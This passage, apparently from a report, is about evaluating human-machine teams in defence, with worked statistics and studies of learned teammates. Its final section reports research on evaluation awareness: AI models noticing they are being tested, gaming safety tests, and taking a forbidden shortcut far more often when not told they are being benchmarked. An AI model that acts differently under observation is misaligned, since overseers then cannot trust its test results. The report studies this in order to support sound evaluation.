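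Taylor's career therefore connects the workshops to the Cognitive Cockpit. A US National Academies report on human-AI teaming also provides evidence that the workshops influenced people outside Britain, since it cites Taylor and Reising's volume when dating the idea of an AI teammate back several decades. By citing the volume, the National Academies acknowledge that someone had the idea early, but this does not show that today's American researchers got their methods from Farnborough.

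Other connections rest on similarity alone. Many recent defence projects let the level of automation rise and fall with the operator's workload, as the PACT levels did. American laboratories and academics such as Rouse had worked on the same idea earlier, so a modern project could have taken it from any of these sources.

By the 2020s, human-machine teaming had become part of the Ministry of Defence's official thinking. *Concept information note 4* (2024), a paper on how people and machines make decisions together, describes its growing use as "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". One reason it gives is that people can no longer keep up with the speed and quantity of data. This is a good argument for giving commanders faster software, but it does not establish that the software should be a team member, since a decision aid can also sort data quickly. The note acknowledges that the terminology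 is still changing. Much of the disagreement about machine teammates comes from people using "team" in different senses.

### Asking a machine to give you a hand

Some definitions of a team are easy for a machine to satisfy. The National Academies quote one from 2007, under which a human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that need to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The operator and version A of the replanning aid arguably qualify, because the aid calculates a route, the operator approves it, and neither can finish the job alone.

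Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of British and American research that they first presented in 2023 at a London congress on soldiers' performance. They describe a team member as someone you can ask to give you a hand. Teamwork in their sense requires collaboration, interaction that adapts as events unfold, and a common goal. They conclude that machines fall short because people and machines usually work alongside each other, with separate functions, in predictable processes and environments. Boardman, who presented the Ministry's human factors integration (HFI) policy in 2016, is another person who connects the older tradition with teaming research.

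All four versions of the replanning aid fail this test. Version A never adapts to the operator. Version B does, but only by taking over after three unanswered alerts, and the operator cannot ask it for any other kind of help. Version C's goal only partly matches the operator's, because its training did not account for a ground commander who mainly wants to see one bridge. The operator could tell a human colleague about the bridge in a sentence. Version D might learn to favour bridges after enough recorded flights, but by then the mission would be over.

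The review is now dated as a general assessment of machines, because software agents have become much more capable since 2023. Many can now take an open-ended request and adjust their work as they go. Developers could connect one to the planner so that the operator could ask for the bridge. Someone would have to test separately whether the agent would volunteer useful information and stay quiet when the operator was busy.

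The word "team" can mislead operators. A good human colleague who knew about a village under the route would mention it, so an operator who thinks of the aid as a colleague may take its silence to mean that there is no village. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, an account of a Dstl project on command and control of warships, warn that treating software agents as people is potentially dangerous. They also think that operators need to learn an agent's limitations much as they would those of a new crew member. Operators can follow both pieces of advice if they learn those limitations by working with the agent instead of assuming that it behaves like a person.

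### Five places where a team can fail

In a 2018 paper, Dstl scientists avoided the argument about membership by dividing a team's work into five parts that evaluators can examine separately. Taskwork is what each member does to carry out their own job, and teamwork is what members do to help one another and fit their jobs together. The five parts are the person's taskwork and teamwork, the machine's taskwork and teamwork, and the information that has to pass between them.

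| Part | Example in the ground station | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human taskwork | The operator judges whether a route uses too much fuel | The operator misreads the fuel figure |
| Human teamwork | The operator tells the aid about a temporary no-fly area | The operator forgets to enter it |
| Machine taskwork | The aid calculates a route around the radar | The route passes too close |
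| Machine teamwork | The aid holds back a minor message while the operator is busy | It interrupts an urgent radio call |
| Exchange between human and machine | A proposal reaches the operator in a form they can use | The proposal sits behind another window |

The division helps show why a team failed. Suppose an aircraft has 60 seconds to turn away from a radar. The planner takes 5 seconds to calculate a route, the proposal waits 30 seconds while the operator finishes a radio call, the operator takes 20 seconds to check it, and the command takes 10 seconds to reach the aircraft. The total is 65 seconds, so the aircraft turns too late. If the planner and operator were tested separately, the planner would seem fast and the operator's 20-second check would seem acceptable. Doubling the planner's speed would save only 2.5 seconds, while an alert that got the operator's attention 10 seconds into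 the call would save 20 seconds.

In a 2021 framework, IDA, an American defence research institute, recommends something similar. Evaluators would first look at the abilities of the person and of the machine, since either could cause the team to fail, and then at how the two interact. They would consider factors such as the person's training, attitudes and fatigue, and the machine's decision-making algorithms and the knowledge that developers have programmed into it. This closely resembles Dstl's five parts, but anyone trying to find out why human-machine teams fail would probably divide the problem in a similar way.

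Taskwork and teamwork are harder to separate in a trained machine. In version B, a programmer can change the thirty-second limit without touching the route calculation, but in version D, retraining for better routes may also change when the planner makes proposals. If the new planner responds to small changes in the wind, it might propose 12 routes an hour instead of 4. The operator would then be interrupted three times as often, even though each route was better, and an evaluator who tested only the routes would report an improvement and miss the extra interruptions.

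### CAPTEAM and the decisions that matter

The Dstl paper also presents CAPTEAM, a method in which raters judge a team on its critical mission decisions. An operator might make 50 decisions on a mission, but a mistake could lead to the loss of an aircraft in only 3 of them. If the operator gets one of those 3 wrong and the other 49 decisions right, the overall success rate is 98 per cent, but the rate for critical decisions is 67 per cent. The lower figure is a better guide to whether the mission was safe.

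Evaluators need to choose the critical decisions before the mission. If they choose afterwards, they will tend to pick the decisions that went wrong and overlook equally dangerous ones that the crew handled well. Tate and Cooke's project chose in advance in a comparable way, by studying a complex air defence scenario and marking "hot-spots", moments when the difficulty of a decision or the speed it required would put the command system under pressure. For each hot-spot, the team considered how to divide the decision between people and machines.

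Choosing the critical decisions in advance is harder with a trained planner. Designers of version A know that the decision to approve a detour is critical. Version C might create a critical decision that nobody foresaw, for example by sending two aircraft through the same narrow gap a minute apart. Evaluators could run the planner through many simulated missions before the trial and add any new critical decisions they find to the list.

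### The Strike Warrior III correlations

Dstl's main evidence for its ratings comes from Strike Warrior III, a 2011 trial. Ratings of awareness and decision quality correlated with the probability of mission success, but ratings of effort did not. A designer would hope for this result, because it suggests that awareness and good decisions contribute to success and that working harder does not make up for their absence.

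How far the result can be trusted depends on how the evaluators estimated the probability of success. The crew or expert observers could estimate it, or engineers could restart the simulation many times from a critical decision and count the successes. With 100 reruns and a true probability of 70 per cent, the estimate from such a count would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The reruns would also require a model of what the operator would do after the decision, so this method would also involve judgement.

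If the same people supplied all the ratings, their general impression of the crew could produce a correlation by itself. Suppose a rating of awareness *A* is the sum of a specific judgement *a* and a general impression *g*, and a rating of the chance of success *S* is the sum of *s* and the same *g*:

*A* = *a* + *g*

*S* = *s* + *g*

If the specific judgements are unrelated to each other and to the impression, the correlation between the two ratings is:

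Var(*g*) / √(Var(*A*) Var(*S*))

If the impression has a variance of 30 and each specific judgement has a variance of 70, the correlation is 30/100, or 0.3. A modest correlation could therefore appear even if awareness had nothing to do with success. Knowing the outcome could have the same effect, as it can when operators rate their own awareness.

The absence of a correlation for effort does not necessarily answer the objection that general impressions inflate ratings. Raters generally regard high awareness and good decisions as virtues, but high effort can be a sign of commitment or of a crew in difficulty, so a favourable impression would not necessarily raise or lower the effort rating. Two real effects could also cancel out if crews succeed more often when they try harder but also have to try harder on missions that are going badly.

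The easiest remedy is to have one group rate awareness and another estimate the chance of success, without seeing each other's ratings. The ratings might still agree because both groups heard the same confident voice on the radio and formed similar impressions of the crew. Measuring success from the simulator's records would avoid that problem too.

Even a sound correlation may not carry over to a different machine. Suppose half the operators in a trial are aware of the situation and catch every flawed route, and the other half catch none. Each mission has one critical route. The table shows the results for two planners.

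| Planner's sound routes | Success with aware operators | Success with unaware operators | Correlation between awareness and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 0.16 |

The operators are the same in both rows, and awareness helps them catch the planner's mistakes in the same way. The correlation falls only because the better planner makes fewer mistakes for them to catch. An evaluator who saw the correlation drop from 0.42 to 0.16 after an update might conclude that awareness no longer mattered and remove the displays that support it. The squadron would then have nobody able to catch the remaining 5 per cent. In 2011 nobody had to allow for a planner that improved between sessions of a trial, but anyone who repeats the method with version D will need to report the planner's error rate beside the correlation.

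### Maturity and risk

The 2018 paper includes a seven-level model of human-machine team maturity. A team's level gives a commander a quick summary, much as the nine technology readiness levels that defence projects use summarise how far equipment has progressed from an idea towards service. The steps between levels may not be equal, so averaging levels across teams has the same problem as averaging workload ratings.

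A single overall level can also hide differences between the parts of a team. Suppose assessors applied a seven-level scale to each of Dstl's five parts, and gave the ground station 6 for human taskwork, 5 for human teamwork, 6 for machine taskwork, 2 for machine teamwork and 3 for the exchange. The average would be 4.4, above the middle of the scale, even though the aid interrupts at the wrong moments and the operator has trouble understanding its messages. This may not matter much in a quiet search over open water, but in a mission with many radars the machine teamwork score is a better guide than the average.

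It is also unclear what the level should apply to. If an operator has flown 50 missions with version C, the pair could have a high level, which would stay valid as long as the operator stayed in practice. If engineers then replaced C with a retrained planner, the operator would still be experienced and the software might be better, but the two would never have worked together. Like a predictability rating, the level should therefore come with a software version number, as well as the name of the operator or group of operators.

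As its name suggests, Dstl's mission-teaming risk matrix sets the risk of the mission against the risk that comes from teaming, so a team can be good enough for one task but not another. A simplified matrix for the ground station might look like this, with the squadron's response in each cell.

| Mission | Operators practised with this planner | Operators new to this planner |
|---|---|---|
| Search over open sea | Normal use | Operator checks every route |
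| Search near known radars | Normal use, with a simulator session each month | Simulator session before the mission |
| Search above friendly troops | Second operator checks every route | Use the previous planner |

The matrix makes people discuss the mission and the team together, which the HFI risk register does not require. It is also easy to use with a machine that changes, if somebody notices the change. For example, an update on Wednesday night would move every operator in the squadron from the middle column to the right-hand one. The matrix will not show this move if the squadron defines "practised" by hours spent with any version of the aid.

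Like other risk matrices, this one loses detail at the boundaries. If "practised" means at least 20 missions with the current planner, an operator with 19 missions is in the same column as one with none, and in a different column from one with 20. Operators in squadrons that update the planner every week would never reach 20, so they would stay in the right-hand column unless their squadrons updated less often or found a faster way to practise.

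### One replanning event, step by step

The paper's most detailed tool for examining teamwork is REMEDE (recognise, evaluate, mitigate, execute, dialogue and effects). The first four terms describe a team's response to a problem, roughly in order. Dialogue continues throughout, and effects are the results. The table applies each word's ordinary meaning to the radar that comes on twenty minutes into the search.

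| Element | The operator | The aid | What an evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Answers the alert | Detects the radar and raises the alert | Seconds from the radar's appearance to the answer |
| Evaluate | Judges whether the search is still worth the risk | Works out which aircraft is in danger | Whether both assessments match the simulator's records |
| Mitigate | Adds any constraint the aid lacks | Proposes a route | Whether a safe option exists before time runs out |
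| Execute | Approves the route | Sends it to the aircraft | Seconds from approval to the turn |
| Dialogue | Asks about the route and informs others | Shows what has changed and why | Which questions the operator asked and what answers they got |
| Effects | | | Aircraft lost, fuel left and area unsearched |

Now suppose the aid is version D and the mission is Thursday's, after an update. The operator answers the alert in 6 seconds and sees that the second aircraft is in danger. The aid proposes a route south of the radar. On Tuesday it went north around the same radar, and before take-off the operator had told a helicopter crew that the southern side would be clear. The operator checks the distance from the radar and the fuel, finds both acceptable, and approves the route after 30 seconds. The aircraft turns in time and avoids the radar, but then comes uncomfortably close to the helicopter.

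An evaluator would probably rate recognition, mitigation and execution highly. Evaluation was incomplete because neither the operator nor the aid took the helicopter into account. Dialogue was worse, because the aid did not point out that the updated planner had chosen a different side, and the operator did not warn the helicopter crew after approving the route. A single rating for the whole event would have recorded a near miss without showing where to look for the cause.

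The event also shows why evaluators should rate dialogue by the messages, not the outcome. If the helicopter had landed ten minutes earlier, the effects would have been perfect, but the operator and the aid would still have failed to exchange the same information and would be just as likely to fail again.

The six ratings overlap, which makes them awkward to add up. The proposal, the approval and the turn would all have been late if the operator had taken 40 seconds to answer the alert, so one lapse could have lowered four ratings. Raters could avoid this by judging each element on what was possible when it began. An operator who answered the alert late but used the remaining 20 seconds well would then get a poor rating for recognition and a good one for execution.

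### What it would take to validate REMEDE

When Dstl published REMEDE in 2018, nobody had validated it. The STRATUS trials offered a chance to do so, but Dstl appears to have published no results from them by early December 2026. For now, REMEDE is a sensible checklist for discussing an event, but nobody has shown that its ratings can support a decision to accept one system over another.

Agreement between raters would be an obvious thing to test, and simple percentages can exaggerate it. Suppose two experts each rate the dialogue as good in 90 of 100 events and agree with each other on 90. If they had given the same number of good ratings at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

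κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

That is much less impressive than 90 per cent. The two experts agree that the dialogue was bad in only 5 events, and those are the events the squadron most needs them to identify.

Testing validity requires a different experiment. The experimenter could delay all of the aid's messages by fifteen seconds in some missions and give it the wrong fuel figures in others. If the ratings are valid, raters who do not know which fault is present should score dialogue lower for the delay and evaluation lower for the wrong figures. If either fault lowered all six ratings, they would reflect one general judgement rather than six separate elements. Engineers could use version A, because the experiment needs a machine whose faults they can control.

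### Teams on a warship

Dstl's best-documented later work on teaming is the Intelligent Ship project, which explored how several software agents and several people might run a future warship together. It ran in three phases and ended by 2024. Tate, Purvis and colleagues, in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, report on the second phase, which finished in March 2022. Ten applications from different companies and one of Dstl's own research tools exchanged data over a shared network, covering jobs such as navigation, threat assessment, engineering control and recovery from damage. Royal Navy advisers acted as operators in four evaluation events.

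The evaluators collected the operators' own ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust in automation. Although the project's stated subject was teaming, these measures date from earlier decades and assess individuals. They could show whether an operator felt overloaded, but not whether the cause was the navigation agent, the operator's own task or the way the operator and agent exchanged information.

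The team also decided against comparing the new system with the Navy's current one. The Navy's structures, roles and training suit its current equipment. Serving operators have so much practice with that equipment that they might judge the agents only on how well they supported existing procedures, and some of the agents were less than two years old. A direct comparison would probably have favoured the current system for reasons that had little to do with teaming, so it made sense to avoid one. But without any comparison, a moderate workload rating is hard to interpret.

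The network offers an alternative. Agents send requests through it rather than directly to each other, so engineers can replace one application with another that does a similar job without rewriting the rest. An experimenter could change only the navigation agent and keep the operators, scenario and other agents the same. If the team did worse with a navigation agent that had done better when tested alone, the problem would be how that agent worked with the rest of the team. Experimenters could compare the old and retrained versions of an agent in the same way.

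Dstl's five parts are no longer enough for a team with so many members. In a team of 5 people and 10 agents there are 105 possible pairs. Ten of these are between people, 50 are between a person and an agent, and 45 are between agents. The 2018 division does not cover the pairs of agents because it was designed for one person and one machine. Tate and Cooke's term for the whole arrangement, "human-machine and machine-machine teaming", includes them.

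In Tate and Cooke's example of a conflict between agents, one agent requests a heading that avoids a collision, another requests a heading that gives a weapon a clear line of sight, and a third has data on how much power is available. Another piece of software, called an arbitrator, has to resolve such conflicts in a way that people can understand. The project tried an arbitrator called CIAO, which used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In the third phase, the team also considered written rules and optimisation algorithms, and weighed the options by how fast and complex each decision was and how much explanation it needed.

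A learned arbitrator could have the same trouble with updates as an operator. If CIAO had learned that one navigation agent was usually right near the coast, and engineers then replaced that agent with one that was better in open water but worse near the coast, CIAO would keep favouring the new agent near the coast. This would not be visible on screen, because the operator would receive only the final ranking.

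The project team concluded from the evaluations that the system might need a manager for the whole team, possibly another software agent. The manager would divide up tasks, help people keep control and awareness, and support trust that matched the evidence. It would need live estimates of how well the team was working. Self-ratings after a mission come too late, so measures of exchange and coordination would have to come from the system's own records, such as how long proposals had waited and how often operators had rejected them.

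Tate and Cooke also see a case for training operators and agents together, because agents that learn will be "inexperienced" in some situations. Warships rarely meet serious threats, so there are few recordings of such encounters to learn from. Agents may have to learn from other ships or from simulations, while their operators learn what the agents cannot yet do.

### What team measures add

The simplest reason to measure the whole team is that evaluators cannot work out its performance from its members' scores. Suppose an operator working alone chooses a good route in 70 out of 100 situations, and the planner alone in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 6 situations, so a team that always picked the better of the two routes would succeed in 94. In the trial, the team succeeds in 76, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the planner alone. Separate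 tests of the operator and the planner would not have shown that the operator rejects more good routes than bad ones.

An update can increase the team's score while making the teamwork worse. If the planner alone improves from 80 to 88 good routes per 100 and the team improves from 76 to 80, the team has gone from 4 below the planner to 8 below it, perhaps because the operator distrusts the new routes. A squadron that looked only at the team's score might not ask why the team gained only half as much as the planner. It should not respond to the gap by removing the operator, however, because the operator may catch the rare route that would take an aircraft over friendly troops, and a count of good routes gives that no extra weight.

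Expert raters can judge things that such counts leave out, like whether an interruption was worth it or whether the operator asked a sensible question. A trained partner is harder for them to judge, because an expert who watches the planner go north sees only one decision. Engineers can rerun the moment with the aircraft's fuel at 41, 42 and 43 per cent and may find that the planner goes north at 41 and south at 42. The expert could not have seen this, and could reasonably have rated the planner's behaviour as steady.

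Experts also apply standards from teams they know. A former navigator may mark down a strange route that would have worked, or rate an aid highly because its messages are polite and well timed, even though its routes are bad. Evaluators can guard against both errors by asking for the rating before the expert learns the outcome, then comparing it with the results of the reruns. They can also show experts unlabelled recordings from the old and new versions of the planner in random order. If the ratings differ, the update has changed something that an experienced person can notice. The reruns may show a difference even when the ratings do not.

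The largest omission is the engineers who choose the recordings for retraining version D, whom the expert does not watch. Their choices determine much of how the aid will behave on the next mission. When an operator reports that the planner keeps interrupting radio calls, and the engineers change the training to stop it, that is teamwork in any ordinary sense. This happens between missions, in messages and meetings, so an evaluator who rates only what happens at the control station will not record it.

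## Partners that learn

In a conventional human factors trial, the supplier delivers a machine and experimenters train twenty or so operators until their scores level off. The operators then carry out simulated missions, and the evaluators report an average with a margin of error. The result is a good guide to later missions only if four assumptions hold:

1. The partner stays the same.
2. One copy of the partner represents the rest.
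3. The operator's adjustment to the partner settles.
4. The partner does not react to being tested.

The table applies these to the four versions of the replanning aid and to a human crew member.

| Assumption | A and B: written rules | C: trained, then frozen | D: retrained between missions | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Holds | Holds | Fails at each update | Fails, because people learn, forget and tire |
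| One copy represents the rest | Holds | Holds for exact copies, fails for a planner from another training run | Holds for copies of one version, fails for later versions | Fails |
| Adjustment settles | Usually holds | Usually holds, perhaps slowly | Fails if updates come faster than operators adjust | Fails in part, because each person adjusts to the other |
| No reaction to testing | Usually holds | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |

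The last assumption can fail even when software follows written rules. American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had installed engine software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Somebody had to write that rule, and an investigator could find it, but a trained machine can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

Human teammates violate all four assumptions to some degree, and psychologists who study crews have long had to allow for this. They recruit many crews, observe each more than once and try not to generalise from one navigator. Evaluators of learned partners can do the same. They also have an advantage over the psychologists, because engineers can save a copy of a planner and run it unchanged a year later.

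### Early experiments with cooks and card players

Many experiments on learned partners use cooperative games. In 2019 the usual way to train a strong game-playing agent was self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an agent could also work with people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup by putting three onions in a pot and waiting for them to cook, and try to serve as many soups as they can before time runs out.

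One of their agents trained by self-play, another with a population of other agents, and a third with a program that imitated people. The team recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided the recordings at random into two groups. They used one group, about eight games per kitchen, to build the third agent's training partner and the other to build a second imitation program. They first tested all three agents with this second program. The two agents that had never trained with human data did far worse with it than with partners like themselves.

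The team then recruited 60 people online, and each person played in five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained on human data scored higher than the other two types. In the remaining two kitchens, it scored about the same as the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation.

Carroll and colleagues suspected that people had narrowed the gap by adapting. In one kitchen, the self-play agent kept trying to deliver soup by a particular path even when the other player was standing in it. Real players could learn to step aside, but the simulated person could not. Tests with simulated operators may therefore overstate how much an awkward partner lowers the score. They also miss the effort of adjusting to that partner, which a workload rating might detect.

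Coordination is harder still in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints. Agents that train together can invent private codes, such as using a hint about red or yellow cards to mean that the newest card is safe to play. When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, they scored barely above zero out of a possible 25.

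In 2021 Siu and colleagues paired people with a rule-based Hanabi agent and a learned one, without telling them which was which. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have called the two equally good. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise stated that human players considered rule-based agents better teammates, even though learned agents had come to perform slightly better.

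A larger experiment four years later suggests that people's dislike of learned partners depended on which one they worked with.

### Newer partners and repeated games

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, in random order and without knowing what kind of agents they were. The team treated the first game with each agent as practice. Agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages private codes, were rated among the highest for teamwork, above the rule-based agents. The rule-based agent and the type of learned agent from the 2021 study received similar ratings this time, so the preference found in that study may be less robust than it first looked.

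Team scores were again a poor guide to what people thought of their partners. The correlation between score and teamwork rating was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded. At 0.20, scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Players could also press a button to mark a move as questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43 per cent concerned a card already known to be unplayable. A few obviously bad moves may damage a partner's reputation more than many slightly weak ones. In the ground station, a route straight towards a known radar could have the same effect.

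*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also used a human partner. In one of its three studies, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The purpose was to develop questionnaires on cooperation and teaming, and including a human partner helps because a good human teammate should score well on a good teamwork scale. The learned agent had trained with the rule-based one and may have picked up its way of playing, which limits how far the comparison between the two agents generalises.

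*CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts to a new partner during play, without retraining. Participants played Overcooked with seven agents in each of three kitchens, for a total of 21 games after a warm-up. Because the agent adjusts during play, the first assumption can fail within a single session. An average over all the games would combine the agent's behaviour before and after it had adjusted, so evaluators should report the score for each game.

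*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a military pilot study in which participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a strike mission with no assistance, with a conventional autopilot, and with a simplified AI agent that recommended when it should take control. Participants flew each mode twice and completed the familiar NASA-TLX and SART questionnaires after every flight.

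| Mode | Mission performance | Missed strikes | NASA-TLX (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommendations | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

These figures are encouraging, but practice could explain part of the improvement. Paul and colleagues list the flights as unassisted, autopilot, AI, then the same three again, with essentially the same mission each time. If everyone flew in that order, the AI flights came two places later on average than the unassisted ones. If practice alone added five points per flight, it would account for 10 of the 24 points between those modes. Reversing the order of the last three flights would give every mode the same average position, and would remove this bias if practice helped equally at each step.

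All these designs use more than one game or flight, but Siu and colleagues' whole experiment took each participant 30 to 90 minutes. A squadron may use a planner for months. None of the experiments replaced a partner with an updated version halfway through. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), the briefing that set out IDA's framework, listed longer time scales and machine learning among the next steps, and the newer experiments have made only a small start on them.

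### How many planners to test

Two agents trained by the same method can behave differently, because training usually starts from random numbers and different numbers can lead to different behaviour. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes a Hanabi agent, trained by self-play, that averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself but 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in those starting numbers. Its score dropped even though the researchers had chosen it because it worked relatively well with others.

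To see what this does to a trial, suppose developers train many route planners by the same method, and each mission gets a score out of 100. Planners' average scores have a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5. Operators' average scores have a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10. If *k* planners each fly with the same *n* operators, the standard error of the overall average is:

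√(25/*k* + 100/*n*)

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One planner, 20 operators | √(25 + 5) | 5.5 |
| One planner, 200 operators | √(25 + 0.5) | 5.0 |
| Five planners, the same 20 operators | √(5 + 5) | 3.2 |

Recruiting 180 more operators hardly helps, because they all meet the same planner and the trial still has a sample of one. Five planners and 20 operators give a much better estimate with 100 missions instead of 200. (The formula leaves out luck during a mission and the chance that a particular operator suits a particular planner. Both would raise the standard errors.)

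An even smaller design needs only 20 missions. The experimenter divides the 20 operators into five groups of four and gives each group a different planner, and the formula still gives 3.2. But this design is worse for comparing two of the planners. Different people flew with each, so differences between operators alone give the comparison a standard error of about 7. Those differences cancel out when every operator flies with every planner.

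None of this applies if the squadron is buying one frozen planner and wants to know how well operators work with it. The formula then leaves out the variation between planners, so adding operators is the right way to make the estimate more precise. The standard error falls from 2.2 with 20 operators to 0.7 with 200.

It matters when someone makes a wider claim. A supplier might say that its training method produces good teammates, or the Ministry of Defence might accept version D based on today's planner and expect the same from next month's. Version D's updates may differ less than separately trained planners do, since each starts from an earlier version, but they may differ more if the new recordings come from a different kind of terrain. Engineers who have kept earlier versions could use those as the sample.

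Testing five planners improves the estimate of their average score but does not establish how much planners vary. If the five scores have a standard deviation of 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 14, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The squadron needs to know the true standard deviation because it will use version D's planners one at a time. With an average of 80 and a true standard deviation of 5, about one planner in six would score below 75.

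The same problem limits how far the 2025 Hanabi results generalise. Siu and colleagues tested eight agents, one instance of each type. They can say with some confidence how people rated those agents, but their conclusions about what makes a good agent are less secure. Each measure of the agents' own behaviour has only eight values to correlate with hundreds of ratings, and recruiting more participants would not have added to those eight.

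### Whether a pair beats the better of the two alone

A high team score does not show that teamwork produced it. The most extensive evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

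Results varied around the average. The pair tended to beat both the people and the AI working alone when people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice or could not tell which advice was good. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. These findings matter for a route planner because replanning a route is a decision, and each successful update makes the planner stronger relative to the operator.

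Pairs will not necessarily lose. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before current models, and most people in such experiments have little time to learn a partner's weaknesses. An operator who has used the same planner for months may be better at deciding when to overrule it, but that effect of experience needs to be measured.

The trial therefore needs at least two baselines. Operators fly some missions without the aid, and engineers run the aid through the same missions without an operator. Without the second baseline, an operator and aid that together beat the operator alone but not the aid alone, like the pair in the previous chapter, would look like a complete success.

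Some tasks have no useful solo baseline. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, neither cook could serve a dish alone, so any pair that served one soup would beat both solo scores. A human partner is the better comparison there. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used both kinds of baseline in another kitchen, where a person could work alone. The 25 users tried four agents, and the average score with an expert human partner was 3.25. Only one agent, CoMeDi, scored higher (*p* = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because testing four agents makes it more likely that one will do so by chance.

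Human baselines also need to be chosen carefully. Pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points, compared with 15.75 for people paired with the best agent from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. However, *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon games once a perfect score is no longer possible, which biases the records. The fair comparison is with pairs of people from the same trial, who have had the same practice and cannot leave early.

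### Operators who never finish adjusting

Operators' scores may never level off with version D. The European Defence Agency describes a fictional drone operator using an AI-guided weapon in the field for only the third time. The agency's working group expects newer versions of the AI to behave differently and operators to adjust their expectations through training.

A simple model shows how much the interval between updates matters. Suppose a fully adjusted operator scores 80. Each update lowers the score by 10 points, because the operator has to learn the new planner's habits, and each mission removes a fifth of whatever loss remains. The losses after one update are 10, 8, 6.4 points and so on, which add up to:

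10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points

Spread over the missions between updates, this is the average loss per mission once updates have become routine.

| Missions between updates | Average loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 70 |
| 10 | 5 | 75 |
| 25 | 2 | 78 |
| 50 | 1 | 79 |

A conventional trial would give 80 in every case. A squadron that flew five missions between updates would get 70, even though its operators were as skilled as those in the trial and its planners were as good as the one tested.

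The model also gives a way to judge whether an update is worth having. If it permanently raises a fully adjusted operator's score by 2 points, the squadron recovers the 50 points after 25 missions. If it raises the score by only half a point, recovery takes 100 missions. Real operators will not follow such a regular curve. Some updates may barely lower their scores, and operators who have met several planners may get faster at learning the next. Others may stop trying to predict the planner. A trial with repeated sessions can show which of these happens.

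The first mission with a new planner is worth evaluating in its own right because, for an operator of version D, it most closely resembles the first morning after an update. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination when neither partner has practised with the other. Conventional trials usually treat the first mission as practice and discard the score, as Siu and colleagues did with the first game played with each agent.

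If engineers retrain D on recordings from one squadron, it may learn to suit operators who answer alerts quickly and then work badly with a squadron whose operators wait before answering. Carroll and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in simulation by using different recordings for training and testing. A military trial can guard against it by bringing in operators whose flights the engineers did not use for retraining.

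### Machines that suspect a test

Operators in a simulator know that no aircraft can crash, and some will take risks they would avoid on a real mission. Evaluators now have to consider whether the machine may also behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, concludes that several properties that help people monitor these systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

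Changing supplier may not avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2. The paper criticises the company for not estimating how large the influence was or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse. An evaluator who has only the 43 per cent figure cannot correct a trial result for the influence.

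Experiments that change what the model believes are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of attempts with the line and 34 per cent without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 53 and 57 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. It covers a single artificial task, so it shows that a large effect is possible but not how common such effects are.

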